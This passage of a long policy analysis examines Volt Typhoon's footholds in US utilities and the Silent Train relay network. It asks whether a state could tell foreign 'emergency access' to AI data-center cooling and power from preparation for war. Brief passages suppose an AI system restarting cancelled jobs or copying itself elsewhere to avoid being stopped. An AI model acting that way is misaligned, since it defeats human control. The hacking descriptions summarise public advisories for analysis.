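A week after that announcement, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA and the FBI published the fullest official account of Volt Typhoon, based on what their staff had seen while helping organisations the group had broken into. The agencies confirmed intrusions at multiple organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water (CISA, 2024).

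The agencies described a typical intrusion in some detail:

1. The hackers study the organisation, including its network, its security measures and the habits of its IT staff.
2. They get in through a flaw in equipment that faces the internet, such as a firewall.
3. They obtain an administrator's password and use it to reach the domain controller, the server that checks everyone's logins.
4. They copy the domain controller's database of accounts and crack the passwords on their own machines.
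5. They use these passwords to explore further, often looking for a route to operational technology.
6. They then do very little, apart from returning from time to time to collect fresh passwords.

The hackers rarely installed malware once they were inside. They used valid accounts and the administrative tools already on the network, a practice known as living off the land. An intruder who does this looks much like an employee doing routine maintenance. In some cases the hackers may have used stolen passwords only during working hours. They also deleted selected logs.

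At one water utility, the hackers spent nine months moving between servers. One server was next to the operational technology and held saved connection settings for water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. The agencies thought the hackers could have used these settings to reach the equipment, but did not report that the hackers had done so. The advisory also mentions a confirmed case in which the hackers got into one control system and could have moved to a second. The agencies warned that such access could let someone manipulate the heating and cooling of server rooms, which is very close to what state A would want to do.

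From this evidence, the US agencies judged with high confidence that Volt Typhoon was prepositioning itself on office networks to reach and disrupt operational technology. In American intelligence reports, "high confidence" describes the quality of the evidence behind a judgement, and the judgement can still be wrong. Agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain co-signed the advisory, but it attributes the high-confidence judgement only to the American agencies. Canada's agency thought the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure was probably lower than the threat to American infrastructure.

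The advisory also reported signs that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. That would put the earliest intrusions at about the beginning of 2019, well before the mid-2021 start date Microsoft had given.

### A small utility in Massachusetts

Most victims remain anonymous, but the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, which supply the small Massachusetts towns of Littleton and Boxborough, have allowed their story to be made public. CyberInsider reported that the FBI alerted the utility to a possible intrusion just before Thanksgiving in 2023. Investigators found that the hackers had been in its network since February.

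The hackers had got in through a firewall flaw that had been known for about a year. The utility was already installing monitoring software from Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial equipment, and sped up the work after the FBI's call. Dragos helped remove the hackers and later published a case study, concluding that they had broken in to collect data on operational technology. WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon's Breach* (2025) adds that Dragos linked the intrusion to a wider Chinese effort to preposition in American infrastructure.

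Accounts differ on how far the hackers got. *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, states that they had access to the operational technology network for nearly a year. MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of a trade-press article, states that the hackers were kept out because the utility had separated that network from its office computers. The second account seems more likely. Intruders can steal diagrams of industrial equipment from an ordinary file server, as they did at another victim in the 2024 advisory, so the theft does not show that the hackers reached the equipment.

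Littleton's customers kept their electricity in both versions, but the difference matters for judging the hackers' purpose. If they were inside the controls, they could perhaps have turned something off. The diagrams alone would have helped them do so later, but a spy might also have wanted them.

A utility serving two small towns probably holds few secrets that a foreign intelligence service would want, which suggests that the intruders had a purpose other than espionage. But Littleton may also have been an easy place to practise, or one of many organisations that happened to have the same unpatched firewall. A single case is not enough to show which explanation is right, and the agencies relied on a pattern across many victims.

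### How did the agencies get from behaviour to purpose?

The hackers broke into utilities, collected passwords, looked for industrial controls and then went quiet. The agencies considered this inconsistent with traditional espionage, because they would have expected ordinary spies to choose organisations with valuable information and take it. They inferred, largely by elimination, that the hackers wanted the access for later.

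Some of the observations support this conclusion much better than others.

| What investigators observed | Why it fits preparation for disruption | Does it also fit espionage? |
|---|---|---|
| The victims ran communications, energy, transport and water services, and some were small | Stopping these services would harm the public and could slow the military | Poorly for a small water utility, but well for a telecommunications company |
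| The hackers took little apart from passwords | Keeping the access seems to have been the goal | Poorly, although a patient spy might wait for something worth taking |
| They moved towards operational technology and copied diagrams of it | Anyone who wants to stop physical equipment needs this access and knowledge | Partly, because spies also study a rival's infrastructure |
| They kept access for years and renewed their passwords | Nobody knows when a crisis will come | Yes |
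| They hid what they were doing | The victim will remove access that it finds | Yes |

The best evidence of the intruders' purpose is that they moved towards industrial control systems at organisations with few other secrets. Their long access and concealment did a lot to alarm the public, but are almost useless as evidence of purpose because any competent intruder wants both.

Suppose an analyst begins by thinking espionage is four times as likely as prepositioning, since most state hacking is espionage. Five years of hidden access is about equally likely in either case, so learning of it leaves the odds at 4 to 1 for espionage. Suppose also that hackers preparing for disruption are ten times as likely as spies to look for pump controllers. Finding hackers doing this changes the odds to 10 to 4 in favour of prepositioning. The numbers are invented, and a real analyst would have many cases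 to consider, but the example shows why one kind of observation can outweigh many others.

The evidence that the hackers stole little is also mixed. The agencies' advisory cited industry reports that the hackers did not take data after collecting passwords, and said these were consistent with the agencies' own observations. But it also describes the hackers copying documents about relays, switchgear and industrial control systems from a victim's file server. The agencies read this as further evidence of prepositioning, since the documents would help someone cause physical damage. That reading is reasonable, but the agencies counted both taking nothing and taking something as evidence of prepositioning, so their argument has to rest on what the hackers took.

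When China might use the access also has to be inferred. The advisory refers to a major crisis or conflict with the United States. American officials told newspapers in 2023 that they linked the campaign to a possible invasion of Taiwan, in which China would want to slow the movement of US forces, according to The Record's *CISA, FBI warn of China-linked hackers pre-positioning for 'destructive cyberattacks'*. Guam's location supports that reading, but nobody can tell from a foothold alone whether its holder is waiting for a war or for something else, as a holder of emergency access would be.

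### China's denials and the Geneva meeting

China has denied responsibility from the beginning. In May 2023 Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the first allied advisory a "collective disinformation campaign" and said it lacked evidence. Governments routinely deny espionage, so the denial is weak evidence about who was responsible.

China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center went further in three reports in 2024, arguing that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group and that American agencies and security companies had invented a state campaign to obtain money from Congress. One of its main arguments was that internet addresses linked to Volt Typhoon also appeared in research on a ransomware group called Dark Power. Shared addresses are poor evidence that two groups are the same, because different hackers often hijack the same badly protected devices. A ransomware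 gang also has to reveal itself to its victims to get paid, and nobody has described Volt Typhoon demanding a ransom.

The Chinese centre also accused the United States of disguising its operations as other countries' work. It cited Marble, a CIA tool for hiding or altering text in malware, which WikiLeaks exposed in 2017. Marble has little relevance to this case because the hackers mostly used the victims' own software rather than malware.

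Other Chinese accusations closely resemble the American ones. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time. The ministry warned that disrupting the center could affect communications, finance and electricity. It gave technical details, but the public has only the ministry's word that the NSA was responsible. The reported American preparations against Iran in Nitro Zeus make such an operation believable, but they don't confirm that this one happened.

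Dustin Volz (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* that Chinese officials linked the intrusions into American infrastructure to US support for Taiwan at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The remarks were indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but the American delegation understood them as an admission and a warning.

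Volz cited unnamed people familiar with the meeting, and there is no public transcript. China has not confirmed the account and still publicly denies responsibility. The report is therefore good evidence of what American officials thought they heard, but weaker evidence of what the Chinese officials meant. An official could have been explaining why relations were bad without accepting that China had done the hacking.

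If the Americans understood the meeting correctly, it is stronger evidence for the Taiwan reading than anything found on a server. It also suggests that China saw some use in the United States knowing about the footholds. A foothold may stop working once an opponent discovers it, but it can still make the opponent worry about what else is there.

### What is Silent Train?

Zetter (2026) points out in *Silent Train* that for years officials described Volt Typhoon as exceptionally sophisticated but published little that would let outsiders judge that claim. Black Lotus Labs published much more detail in October 2026, after spending three years tracking a second system that Volt Typhoon used to reach its victims. The lab named this system Silent Train.

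Silent Train works through chains of hijacked devices. The hackers take over several routers, cameras or business servers and pass their connection from one to the next until it reaches the target. They use each chain to enter one target, then clean up and discard it. To return to that target, they build another chain from different devices.

Lead researcher Michael Horka said Volt Typhoon could rebuild a chain of hijacked devices in less than two minutes (Kapko, 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*). Sessions lasted about four hours on average. The hackers used more than 27 classes of device and kept particular kinds for particular positions in the chain. This suggests that they maintained an organised stock of hijacked equipment rather than using whatever was available.

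These short visits are consistent with access that lasts five years, because the hackers do not need to stay connected. If they have a working password and know the network, they can leave for months and return when they want. A network that looks clean to a defender may therefore still be open to the group.

Lumen has notified hundreds of victims, including telecommunications companies, defence contractors, government bodies, satellite communications providers, universities with military connections and operators of infrastructure such as water and rail. Activity was concentrated in Hawaii, California and Texas, which Lumen links to American military operations in the Indo-Pacific. Citing unnamed sources, DiMolfetta (2026) adds in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* that Energy Department facilities were affected.

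"Hundreds" is the number of notifications over three years. It doesn't show how many victims' systems the group could still enter, or how many it could disrupt. Horka also warned that the findings are incomplete because the system changes so quickly. The true number of victims could be higher.

### What did the 2026 findings change?

The hackers often used Silent Train to get into management platforms, the systems from which administrators control many computers or networks at once. They exploited at least four zero-days in these platforms, and probably a fifth. Zero-days are flaws that the makers don't yet know about. The four confirmed flaws have public identifiers, so other people can check that they exist, but they have to rely on Lumen for the link to Volt Typhoon.

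In the older intrusions, the hackers had to move from server to server until they found something important. Once they control a management platform, they may already have the administrative powers they need and no reason to move around. Zorz (2026), in *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network*, notes that this also leaves less for investigators to find. In several cases the hackers also erased or changed logs.

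This makes their purpose harder to infer. Movement towards pumps and breakers was some of the best evidence for prepositioning in 2024. An intruder in a management platform might be able to disrupt a utility without first moving towards that equipment, and could use the same powers to steal the utility's documents.

The newer evidence also points more strongly to espionage than the 2024 advisory did. Horka told Zetter that the hackers had taken documents about military operations and network structure, and passwords that could give them long-term access. He thought they were both spying and prepositioning. By April 2026, an advisory from CISA and its foreign partners listed Volt Typhoon among the groups using hijacked devices to spy and steal data (Bloomberg Government, *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices*, 2026).

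Security researchers at Cisco similarly described a group whose infrastructure overlapped considerably with Silent Train, and which stole encryption keys from the controllers of corporate networks. Such keys would be useful for reading traffic. But Cisco's researchers tracked the group under a separate name, so the thefts they found may not all be Volt Typhoon's work.

Horka's explanation seems the best available. The agencies originally treated espionage and prepositioning almost as competing explanations, but the same group can spy on a defence contractor, preposition itself in a water utility, and do both at a telecommunications company. The military thefts weaken the claim that the group has no interest in intelligence, but they do not explain why it wanted access to water treatment plants.

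### Why did removing the KV botnet not end the access?

Volt Typhoon used the KV botnet to reach its victims, and most of the routers in it belonged to people the group had no interest in. The FBI cut off that route when it deleted the malware from the routers, but this did not change the passwords the hackers had stolen from utilities or remove the hackers from the utilities' networks. Each victim had to do that itself, and could do so only if it knew it had been hacked.

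The group also had another route by then. Lumen first saw consistent Silent Train activity in November 2023, shortly before the first action against the botnet, so the hackers had begun building the replacement before they needed it. Activity increased after a second disruption, probably because losing the botnet made them rely on Silent Train more.

Silent Train is also much harder to dismantle, because there is no permanent network whose removal would stop the other chains. Even if a defender blocks a chain as soon as it is discovered, the hackers can build another in about two minutes, or roughly 0.8 per cent of an average four-hour session. The loss would be greater if the session were at a delicate stage, but removing relays one at a time would still not delay the hackers much.

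Cutting off access at the victim's end is more promising but laborious. CISA advised organisations that found the hackers to assume that every account in the network was compromised. It told them to disconnect from the internet, then reset all passwords and check the settings of their network equipment before reconnecting. A small utility may find it very difficult to do this without interrupting its service. Even a thorough clean-up helps only until the hackers find another flaw, and CISA's advisory describes them returning to the same organisations over several years.

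### Whose domains did the United States seize in 2026?

In August 2026, the US government seized internet domains that Chinese hackers had used against American infrastructure. The published evidence points to a group other than Volt Typhoon, though the seizure could be mistaken for another action against Volt Typhoon because it came two months before the Silent Train report.

The Justice Department (2026) attributed the seized tools to QTFY, a group employed by the company Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology. QScan searched for vulnerable devices and infected them, and QTRouter helped hackers hide where their traffic came from. Victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate. *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* (Greig, 2026) describes the 2024 disruption of Volt Typhoon's botnet as a separate action. CISA's list of other names for Volt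 Typhoon also does not include QTFY's known aliases, QT and QTCYBER.

Volt Typhoon could still have been a customer of QTFY, even if the two are separate groups, but nothing published so far shows this. Lumen's *Inside China-nexus cyber espionage infrastructure* (2026) describes the people behind these tools as a "quartermaster" that supplied several Chinese groups, and US investigators believe that the main users were China's Ministry of State Security and armed forces.

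The August operation had a more immediate effect partly because the seized domains were written into QScan and QTRouter. Both tools needed the domains to communicate and check users' identities, so the FBI could disable both by seizing the domains. Silent Train has no known component of this kind.

US authorities seized another set of domains on 8 October, belonging to a scanning tool and a phishing platform. They attributed the tool and platform to people working for a different Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, according to CircleID's *US Seizes Seven Domains Linked to Alleged Chinese Cyber Espionage Operation*. Neither seizure should be counted as evidence of Volt Typhoon's purpose.

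### What does the public record not show?

Nobody has published an order from a Chinese leader or commander to disrupt American infrastructure through these footholds, or a document that sets out when the group may use them. The conclusion that China would use them in a conflict over Taiwan is based on the choice of targets, officials' judgements and an ambiguous conversation in Geneva. US agencies may have secret intelligence, such as intercepted messages, that settles the matter, but outsiders cannot give that possibility much weight without knowing what the intelligence contains.

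The public evidence for China's involvement is thinner than the confident official statements suggest. The 2024 advisory explains in detail how the hackers worked, but not how the agencies connected them to the Chinese state or which unit directs them. The attribution is still probably right, because Microsoft, Lumen and several governments have reached it and the targets fit Chinese military interests well. However, these judgements are not entirely independent, since the companies and governments share information.

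Public accounts also leave unclear what the hackers could do. They establish that the hackers reached at least one control system and had the means to reach others, but they do not describe a finished plan for shutting off a region's water, or any code that would do it. Stopping one pump is much easier than keeping a city without water while engineers try to restore the supply by hand. Bamber and Shelley's entry for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, which covers mid-2021 to the present, classifies the case as data theft and the hijacking of systems, and does not list disruption.

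Volt Typhoon has apparently never shut anything down, but this is weak evidence of restraint because neither espionage nor prepositioning for a later attack would interrupt operations. The absence of an order to disrupt systems is also weak evidence, since China's leaders wouldn't need to give one until they decided to use the access.

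## Can a host state tell emergency access from preparation for attack?

The agencies that investigated Volt Typhoon had to decide whether the hackers wanted information or were preparing to disrupt services in a war. If state B's investigators found state A's foothold in the cooling controllers of an AI data center, they would have to consider a third possibility, that A was keeping it only for an AI emergency. They could probably rule out ordinary espionage, since cooling controllers hold few secrets. But most of the evidence against espionage would fit emergency access and war preparation equally well.

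### What would each purpose look like?

B's investigators can look at what the intruder targeted, what data it took, what tools it used, how long it has been inside, whether it has planted destructive software (a payload), and whether it can reach power and cooling.

| Sign | Espionage | War preparation | Emergency access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Organisations with valuable information | Services that the armed forces or the public depend on | Data centers that run advanced AI |
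| Data taken | Plenty, chosen for its content | Passwords, network maps and equipment diagrams | The same, and perhaps records of what the AI system is doing |
| Tools | Whatever avoids detection | Whatever avoids detection | Whatever avoids detection |
| Time inside | Often years | Until a war, so possibly years | Until an emergency, so possibly years |
| Destructive payload | None | Perhaps none until the day of the attack | Perhaps none until the emergency |
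| Reach into power and cooling | Little reason for it | Needed to stop the machines physically | Needed if the AI system controls its own computers |

As in the Volt Typhoon case, the host state can't tell emergency access from preparation for attack by looking at the intruder's tools or how long it has been in the network. According to CISA, Volt Typhoon probably copied the password database from three domain controllers at one victim over four years. A state keeping access for an AI emergency would have to update its stolen passwords in much the same way.

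The data A took might even mislead B. A well-designed emergency foothold would involve some spying, since A would need to read the AI system's messages or logs to know when to act. The foothold could therefore look more like espionage than Volt Typhoon did. If A took no data, B might reasonably ask how A planned to recognise an emergency.

An attack on Polish energy companies in December 2025 shows why looking for a destructive payload may not tell a host state whether access is meant for emergencies or for an attack. The attacker sabotaged equipment at more than 30 wind and solar farms and tried to wipe the computers of a plant that heats almost half a million homes and businesses. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, reconstructs what happened beforehand.

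At the heating plant, an intruder explored the network between March and July, mostly during business hours. Many of the machines it looked at had "scada" in their names, a term for software that supervises industrial equipment. In the second half of July the intruder copied the domain controller's database of accounts, then apparently did nothing more until late in the year. This closely matches the US agencies' description of Volt Typhoon. On 29 December the attacker tried to run a wiper, a program that destroys data, but the plant's security software blocked it. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people were behind both periods of activity, but it thought the pattern suggested they were.

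The timing is clearer at some of the wind and solar farms. On 8 December the attacker changed settings on the computers that display the state of a substation's equipment, so that it could send files and commands to them later. The wiper appeared on those computers on the morning of 29 December, and the attacker ran it immediately. An investigator who had checked them the day before would have found evidence of the intrusion but not the wiper.

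Some of the sabotage needed no special software. The attacker logged in to one make of industrial controller with the manufacturer's default password and made it delete its files. Volt Typhoon has also tried default passwords on industrial equipment. Finding no attack software on a breached system is therefore weak evidence that the intruder means no harm.

B would learn more from finding a payload. A program written to ruin the chips permanently would be some evidence against emergency access, since A claims to want only to stop the machines. But A might want permanent damage if it feared that the AI system could restart the machines.

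Access to power and cooling systems is the best evidence against espionage, but it doesn't help the host state tell emergency access from preparation for attack, because state A would need it in an AI emergency and A's army would need it in a war.

### An example with numbers

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that before looking closely at the foothold, B's analysts give espionage a 60 per cent chance, war preparation 35 per cent and emergency access 5 per cent. They then learn that the intruder is in the control systems and has taken no data. They think they would find this 5 per cent of the time if the intruder were a spy, and 60 per cent if it had either of the other purposes.

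To update their beliefs, the analysts multiply each explanation's starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation is true. They then divide each result by the sum of the results, 0.27.

| | Espionage | War preparation | Emergency access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Chance of this evidence | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
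| Updated probability | 11% | 78% | 11% |

Espionage was the most likely explanation but is now unlikely. The probabilities of emergency access and war preparation have both more than doubled, and war preparation is still seven times as likely as emergency access. More evidence of the same kind would not change this ratio, because both explanations account for it equally well.

B needs a sign that is more likely under one of these two purposes than under the other. Suppose the analysts find that the access is confined to AI computing: it reaches the AI servers and the equipment that keeps them running, and nothing else. They give this a 20 per cent chance if A is preparing for war, since A would probably also want ports and military communications, and an 80 per cent chance if A is worried only about AI. The ratio becomes:

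7 × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) = 1.75

War preparation is still more likely, but by less than two to one. That is a big change from a single observation, so B can learn something about A's purpose.

The result also depends on the starting probabilities. No state has publicly admitted to keeping emergency access, so 5 per cent may be too high. At 1 per cent, with war preparation still at 35, the ratio of war preparation to emergency access would start at 35 to 1, and the narrow access would reduce it only to 8.75 to 1. If emergency footholds were common enough to justify 15 per cent, the same evidence would make emergency access the more likely explanation. B has almost no past cases to help it choose between these numbers.

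### Why are AI data centers harder to read than water utilities?

Volt Typhoon's presence at small water and electricity utilities was evidence against espionage because those utilities had few secrets to steal. An AI data center may hold the weights of an expensive model, its developers' research and its customers' data, so an intruder found on the AI servers could easily be there to steal. The example's 5 per cent figure for espionage is reasonable for an intruder who went to the pump controllers and took nothing, but it would be far too low for one found on the servers.

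Some AI data centers also do military work. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn 2026) reports that the Pentagon's cloud and command networks run on the same commercial infrastructure that serves banks and ride-hailing apps. It adds that, according to several news organisations, the US military used Anthropic's model Claude, running on Amazon's cloud, for intelligence assessments and target identification during strikes on Iran. Military ties to AI companies have since grown. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes the Pentagon's agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, announced in May 2026, to make their AI available on classified systems. It also cites reports that Anthropic was helping the NSA use its Mythos model for offensive hacking.

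If B has similar arrangements, shutting down one of its AI data centers could weaken its armed forces, whatever A's reason. A might not know this. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, points out that cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers or where each one's work runs, and that they can move work between buildings. A could therefore stop B's air defence planning when it meant only to stop a commercial AI model.

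Civilian use also makes emergency access hard to tell from preparation for attack. A substation that feeds a data center may also feed a nearby town, and the data center's servers may handle payments for people who have never used the AI model. If B finds an intruder in that substation, the foothold will look much like the ones Volt Typhoon kept in American utilities, even if A wants to reach only the data center.

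### Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone came down near a third data center, in Bahrain, and damaged it, as Amazon confirmed in a statement carried by Fortune (2026). The attacks disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. RUSI considers them the first physical attacks on public cloud infrastructure. Before then, B's analysts might have doubted that an enemy would bother to attack a commercial data center.

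Iranian media said the drone strikes on Amazon's data centers were meant to find out how the sites supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* says it is unclear how a drone strike could reveal this, and that no public information shows whether anyone was using the sites for military purposes. RUSI thinks Iran very probably did not know either. It suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten off foreign investors, hurt American technology companies and disrupt daily life.

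Iran hit an Amazon site in Bahrain again on 1 April, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). In July, Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's Bahrain data center in response to an American attack on a nuclear plant under construction (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*, 2026). *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that by September, Amazon had concluded it could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. The digital rights organisation SMEX cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces also struck at least two data centers in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

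These strikes make war preparation a more plausible explanation for a foothold in a data center. Iran evidently thought the buildings were worth hitting without knowing that they were used for military work, so B cannot dismiss war preparation just because a site is mainly commercial. Military use strengthens the case for an attack, and legal scholars told The Intercept (2026) that it could turn cloud facilities into targets.

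Cooling is also a weak point in wartime. Kahn reports that after the strikes, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that an attacker can shut down a whole data center by disabling part of its cooling equipment. A's foothold would let it do this without a drone. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, attacks through cooling and power controls also leave less evidence of who was responsible. The equipment these controls run carries a heavy load. Amazon and Anthropic's Project Rainier in Indiana, one of the AI sites the article describes, draws an estimated 751 megawatts, and the densest racks of AI chips need liquid cooling.

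Iran's strikes show that states at war attack data centers, but not how often states secretly gain access to them in peacetime to prepare for an attack. Iran used drones and missiles, and nobody has reported that it had hidden access to Amazon's cooling systems.

### The best case for telling the purposes apart

B's investigators could look for a pattern across footholds rather than judge each one by itself. The US agencies reached their conclusion about Volt Typhoon by comparing many victims.

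If A were preparing for war, B would expect to find A's hackers in the networks of ports, railways and military suppliers, perhaps more often near important bases. If A feared only an AI emergency, B should find them only in a few advanced AI data centers. They would avoid military servers where they could and prepare to halt the data centers' machines without destroying them. They would not suddenly expand their access whenever A and B quarrelled over territory.

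A dangerous AI system could also arise in a country friendly to A. If A had footholds in its allies' AI data centers as well, those footholds would be hard to explain as war preparation.

Several such signs together could reverse the odds. If B found three independent signs, each four times as likely under emergency access as under war preparation, the original ratio of 7 to 1 would fall to 7 ÷ 64, or about 0.11, making emergency access roughly nine times as likely as war preparation.

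This is a good argument that the two purposes don't always look identical, but it is a much less convincing description of what B could learn in practice.

When B's investigators report that A's access is confined to AI computing, they mean only that they have found none elsewhere. Suppose that when A's access is wider, B's search misses the rest of it half the time. The chance that the access looks confined then rises from 20 to 60 per cent for war preparation (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), and from 80 to 90 per cent for emergency access (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5). A report of confined access therefore lowers the ratio of war preparation to emergency access from 7 to about 4.7, rather than to the 1.75 it would reach if the search missed nothing. Volt Typhoon stayed hidden in some networks for at least five years, so B may miss wider access more than half the time.

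Narrow access is also less useful in an emergency. An AI system might restart cancelled jobs or copy itself elsewhere, so A would want access to the power and cooling as well as the servers, and perhaps to other data centers. A government that took the danger seriously would therefore build something that looked less like a small, specialised off switch.

A state preparing for war may also have good reasons to keep its access narrow. Under one widely accepted reading of the law of armed conflict, an attacker has to consider more precise methods that would spare civilians. Just Security's example is using a cyber operation to disable particular servers in a data center instead of physically attacking the building. A military lawyer might therefore ask A's hackers for the same limited access that B hopes is a sign of good intentions.

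A state might also want to damage B's AI industry without planning a wider war. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory have modelled AI competition as a contest in which each of two countries builds up its own computing, power and water supplies and can degrade the other's. MAIM, the proposal to deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, would also give states a reason to gain access to AI data centers in advance. Like emergency access, this access would be confined to AI computing. If B's analysts count such sabotage as war preparation, and so raise the chance that war preparation would involve only narrow access from 20 to 60 per cent, the ratio becomes 7 × (0.6 ÷ 0.8), or 5.25.

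Finally, A can imitate whatever B finds reassuring. If B revealed that it worried less about intruders who avoided ports, a state planning a war could avoid ports until later, or use a different group of hackers there. A would be more hesitant to plant footholds in allied countries just to reassure B, since it would risk those friendships. But B would learn of these footholds only if A's allies discovered them and told B, which they might be reluctant to do. A also has less need for secret access in friendly countries, where a telephone call is more likely to work.

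Many of these signs would occur together, so B should not treat them as independent evidence. A hacker told to avoid everything except AI servers will avoid ports, railways and army networks because of that single instruction. If B initially thought war preparation much more likely, a thorough investigation might leave it unsure, but seems unlikely to make it confident that A meant no harm.

### Orders can change

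Even if B learned exactly why A keeps the foothold today, B would not know how A might use it next year. Emergency access is an ordinary foothold plus an instruction about when to use it, and A's leaders can change the instruction without changing the foothold.

Suppose the government that gave the original order loses an election. Two years later, A and B are close to war over an island, and one of A's generals asks what could slow down B's military AI. A's intelligence service already has access to the cooling plant of the data center that runs it, so nobody has to break in or study the equipment. A needs only a new order, which B could not see.

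A state could gain access for emergencies in good faith and later use it to attack. Jervis's warning that good intentions may not last applies to most weapons, but a government cannot use a fortress to invade its neighbour. It can use a foothold in the cooling controls equally well for an emergency intervention or an attack. Buchanan similarly thinks that intrusions that begin as defence can quickly turn into something else.

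The Polish attack may be an example of a group changing how it uses its access. CERT Polska (2026) linked the attack to hackers known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. Analysts had long known of the group's interest in energy companies, but CERT Polska noted that this was the first destructive activity publicly attributed to it. A power company that found the group in its network in 2024 could have said that no sabotage had been publicly attributed to the group.

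The attribution is uncertain, however. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security companies ESET and Dragos linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a different group. If they are right, the case is not evidence that Static Tundra changed its behaviour. Even if CERT Polska is right, the hackers may have intended sabotage from the day they entered the heating plant. Still, the case shows that months of quiet access can end in an attack with very little warning.

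A could try to make its purpose harder to change by limiting what the foothold can do, for example by installing code that can only pause the AI servers for an hour. That would make the access less dangerous, but an hour-long pause in military AI could still help A at the start of a war. And if A's hackers have an administrator's password, they can replace the code whenever they like, even just before an attack. The wiper reached those Polish computers on the same morning that it destroyed their data.

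### Why might a cautious host assume the worst?

B will want to remove the intruder whatever A's purpose is. What B believes about that purpose matters for more serious decisions, such as whether to put its forces on alert or prepare to strike back.

For those decisions, B has to consider the harm from each mistake as well as the probabilities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ignoring real war preparation would harm B twenty times as much as reacting to emergency access as if it were war preparation. B should then treat the access as war preparation whenever the probability of that is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. Starting from odds of 7 to 1 in favour of war preparation, B would need evidence that favoured emergency access by 140 to 1 before it could stop doing so. Finding that the access was confined to AI computing favoured emergency access by only 4 to 1.

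A false alarm may also do serious harm, because a strong reaction could start the conflict that B fears. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, B should act on the more likely explanation, which at odds of 1.75 to 1 is still war preparation. If a false alarm were twice as harmful as a missed warning, B should hold back at those odds. So assuming the worst is not always the cautious choice, though it is when B's leaders fear losing the data center at the start of a war more than they fear provoking one.

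How they weigh those fears depends partly on how vulnerable B is. Jervis argued that a state which can survive a surprise attack "need not act at the first, and ambiguous, sign of menace". B can wait and investigate if its armed forces can move their work to other data centers within minutes. But if most of their AI runs in the one building where A has a foothold, waiting could leave B unable to respond. Jervis added that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, and they may feel more vulnerable than they are.

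Buchanan names three things likely to influence how officials interpret an intrusion: how much they trust the state behind it, how important the network is, and how threatening they consider intrusions in general. All three would count against A if A were B's main rival in AI and B's investigators had found A's hackers in B's largest AI data center. B's leaders could understand the case for emergency access and still decide that they could not rely on it.

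## How do states react when they discover such access?

Once B's engineers have traced the foothold to A, B's leaders could close it quietly, expose it, punish A, break into A's networks in return, or treat it as the start of a war. No government has publicly reported finding emergency access, so the closest evidence comes from footholds that looked like preparation for a conflict. In the three best-known cases, the host state did not use force, although only one of those states clearly found the access on its own.

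### Nitro Zeus and Iran

Nitro Zeus, the American plan for a conflict with Iran, would have disabled Iran's air defences, communications and crucial parts of its power grid. David Sanger and Mark Mazzetti revealed the plan in the New York Times in February 2016. According to their article, reproduced in Equipo Nizkor's *U.S. Had Cyberattack Plan if Iran Nuclear Dispute Led to Conflict* (2016), the project at its height involved thousands of people and cost tens of millions of dollars. American operators had placed electronic implants in Iranian networks. Participants told a documentary crew that the implants could monitor Iran's activities and, if the president ordered it, attack its infrastructure.

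The planners saw Nitro Zeus partly as a way to avoid a larger war, because it gave President Obama an option short of full-scale fighting if Iran struck the United States or its allies. They also warned that it could seriously affect civilians, since turning off a power grid is easier than restarting it. An Iranian engineer who found an implant could not have seen this reasoning.

Meanwhile, American intelligence agencies worked on a narrower plan to disable the underground enrichment plant at Fordo by destroying the circuits that powered its centrifuges. This plan is the closer parallel to emergency access because it targeted one feared facility. If Iranian investigators had found an intruder only at Fordo and concluded that the United States cared only about enrichment, they would have been wrong, because the Pentagon was preparing the wider attack at the same time.

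There is no public evidence that Iran found the implants before the newspapers revealed them. By then the 2015 nuclear agreement had led Washington to shelve the plan, though Sanger and Mazzetti did not report whether anyone had removed the implants. Iran stayed in the agreement, and nobody has publicly tied an Iranian attack to the disclosure. The day after the article appeared, Lin (2016) asked in *What Do We Do In the Aftermath of a Planned Cyberattack* what should happen once such a plan comes to light. Iran's calm is only a partial answer, because the news came when relations were improving. Iran could have reacted differently if it had discovered the implants in 2012, when American officials thought Israel might bomb it at any time.

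### American code in Russia's power grid

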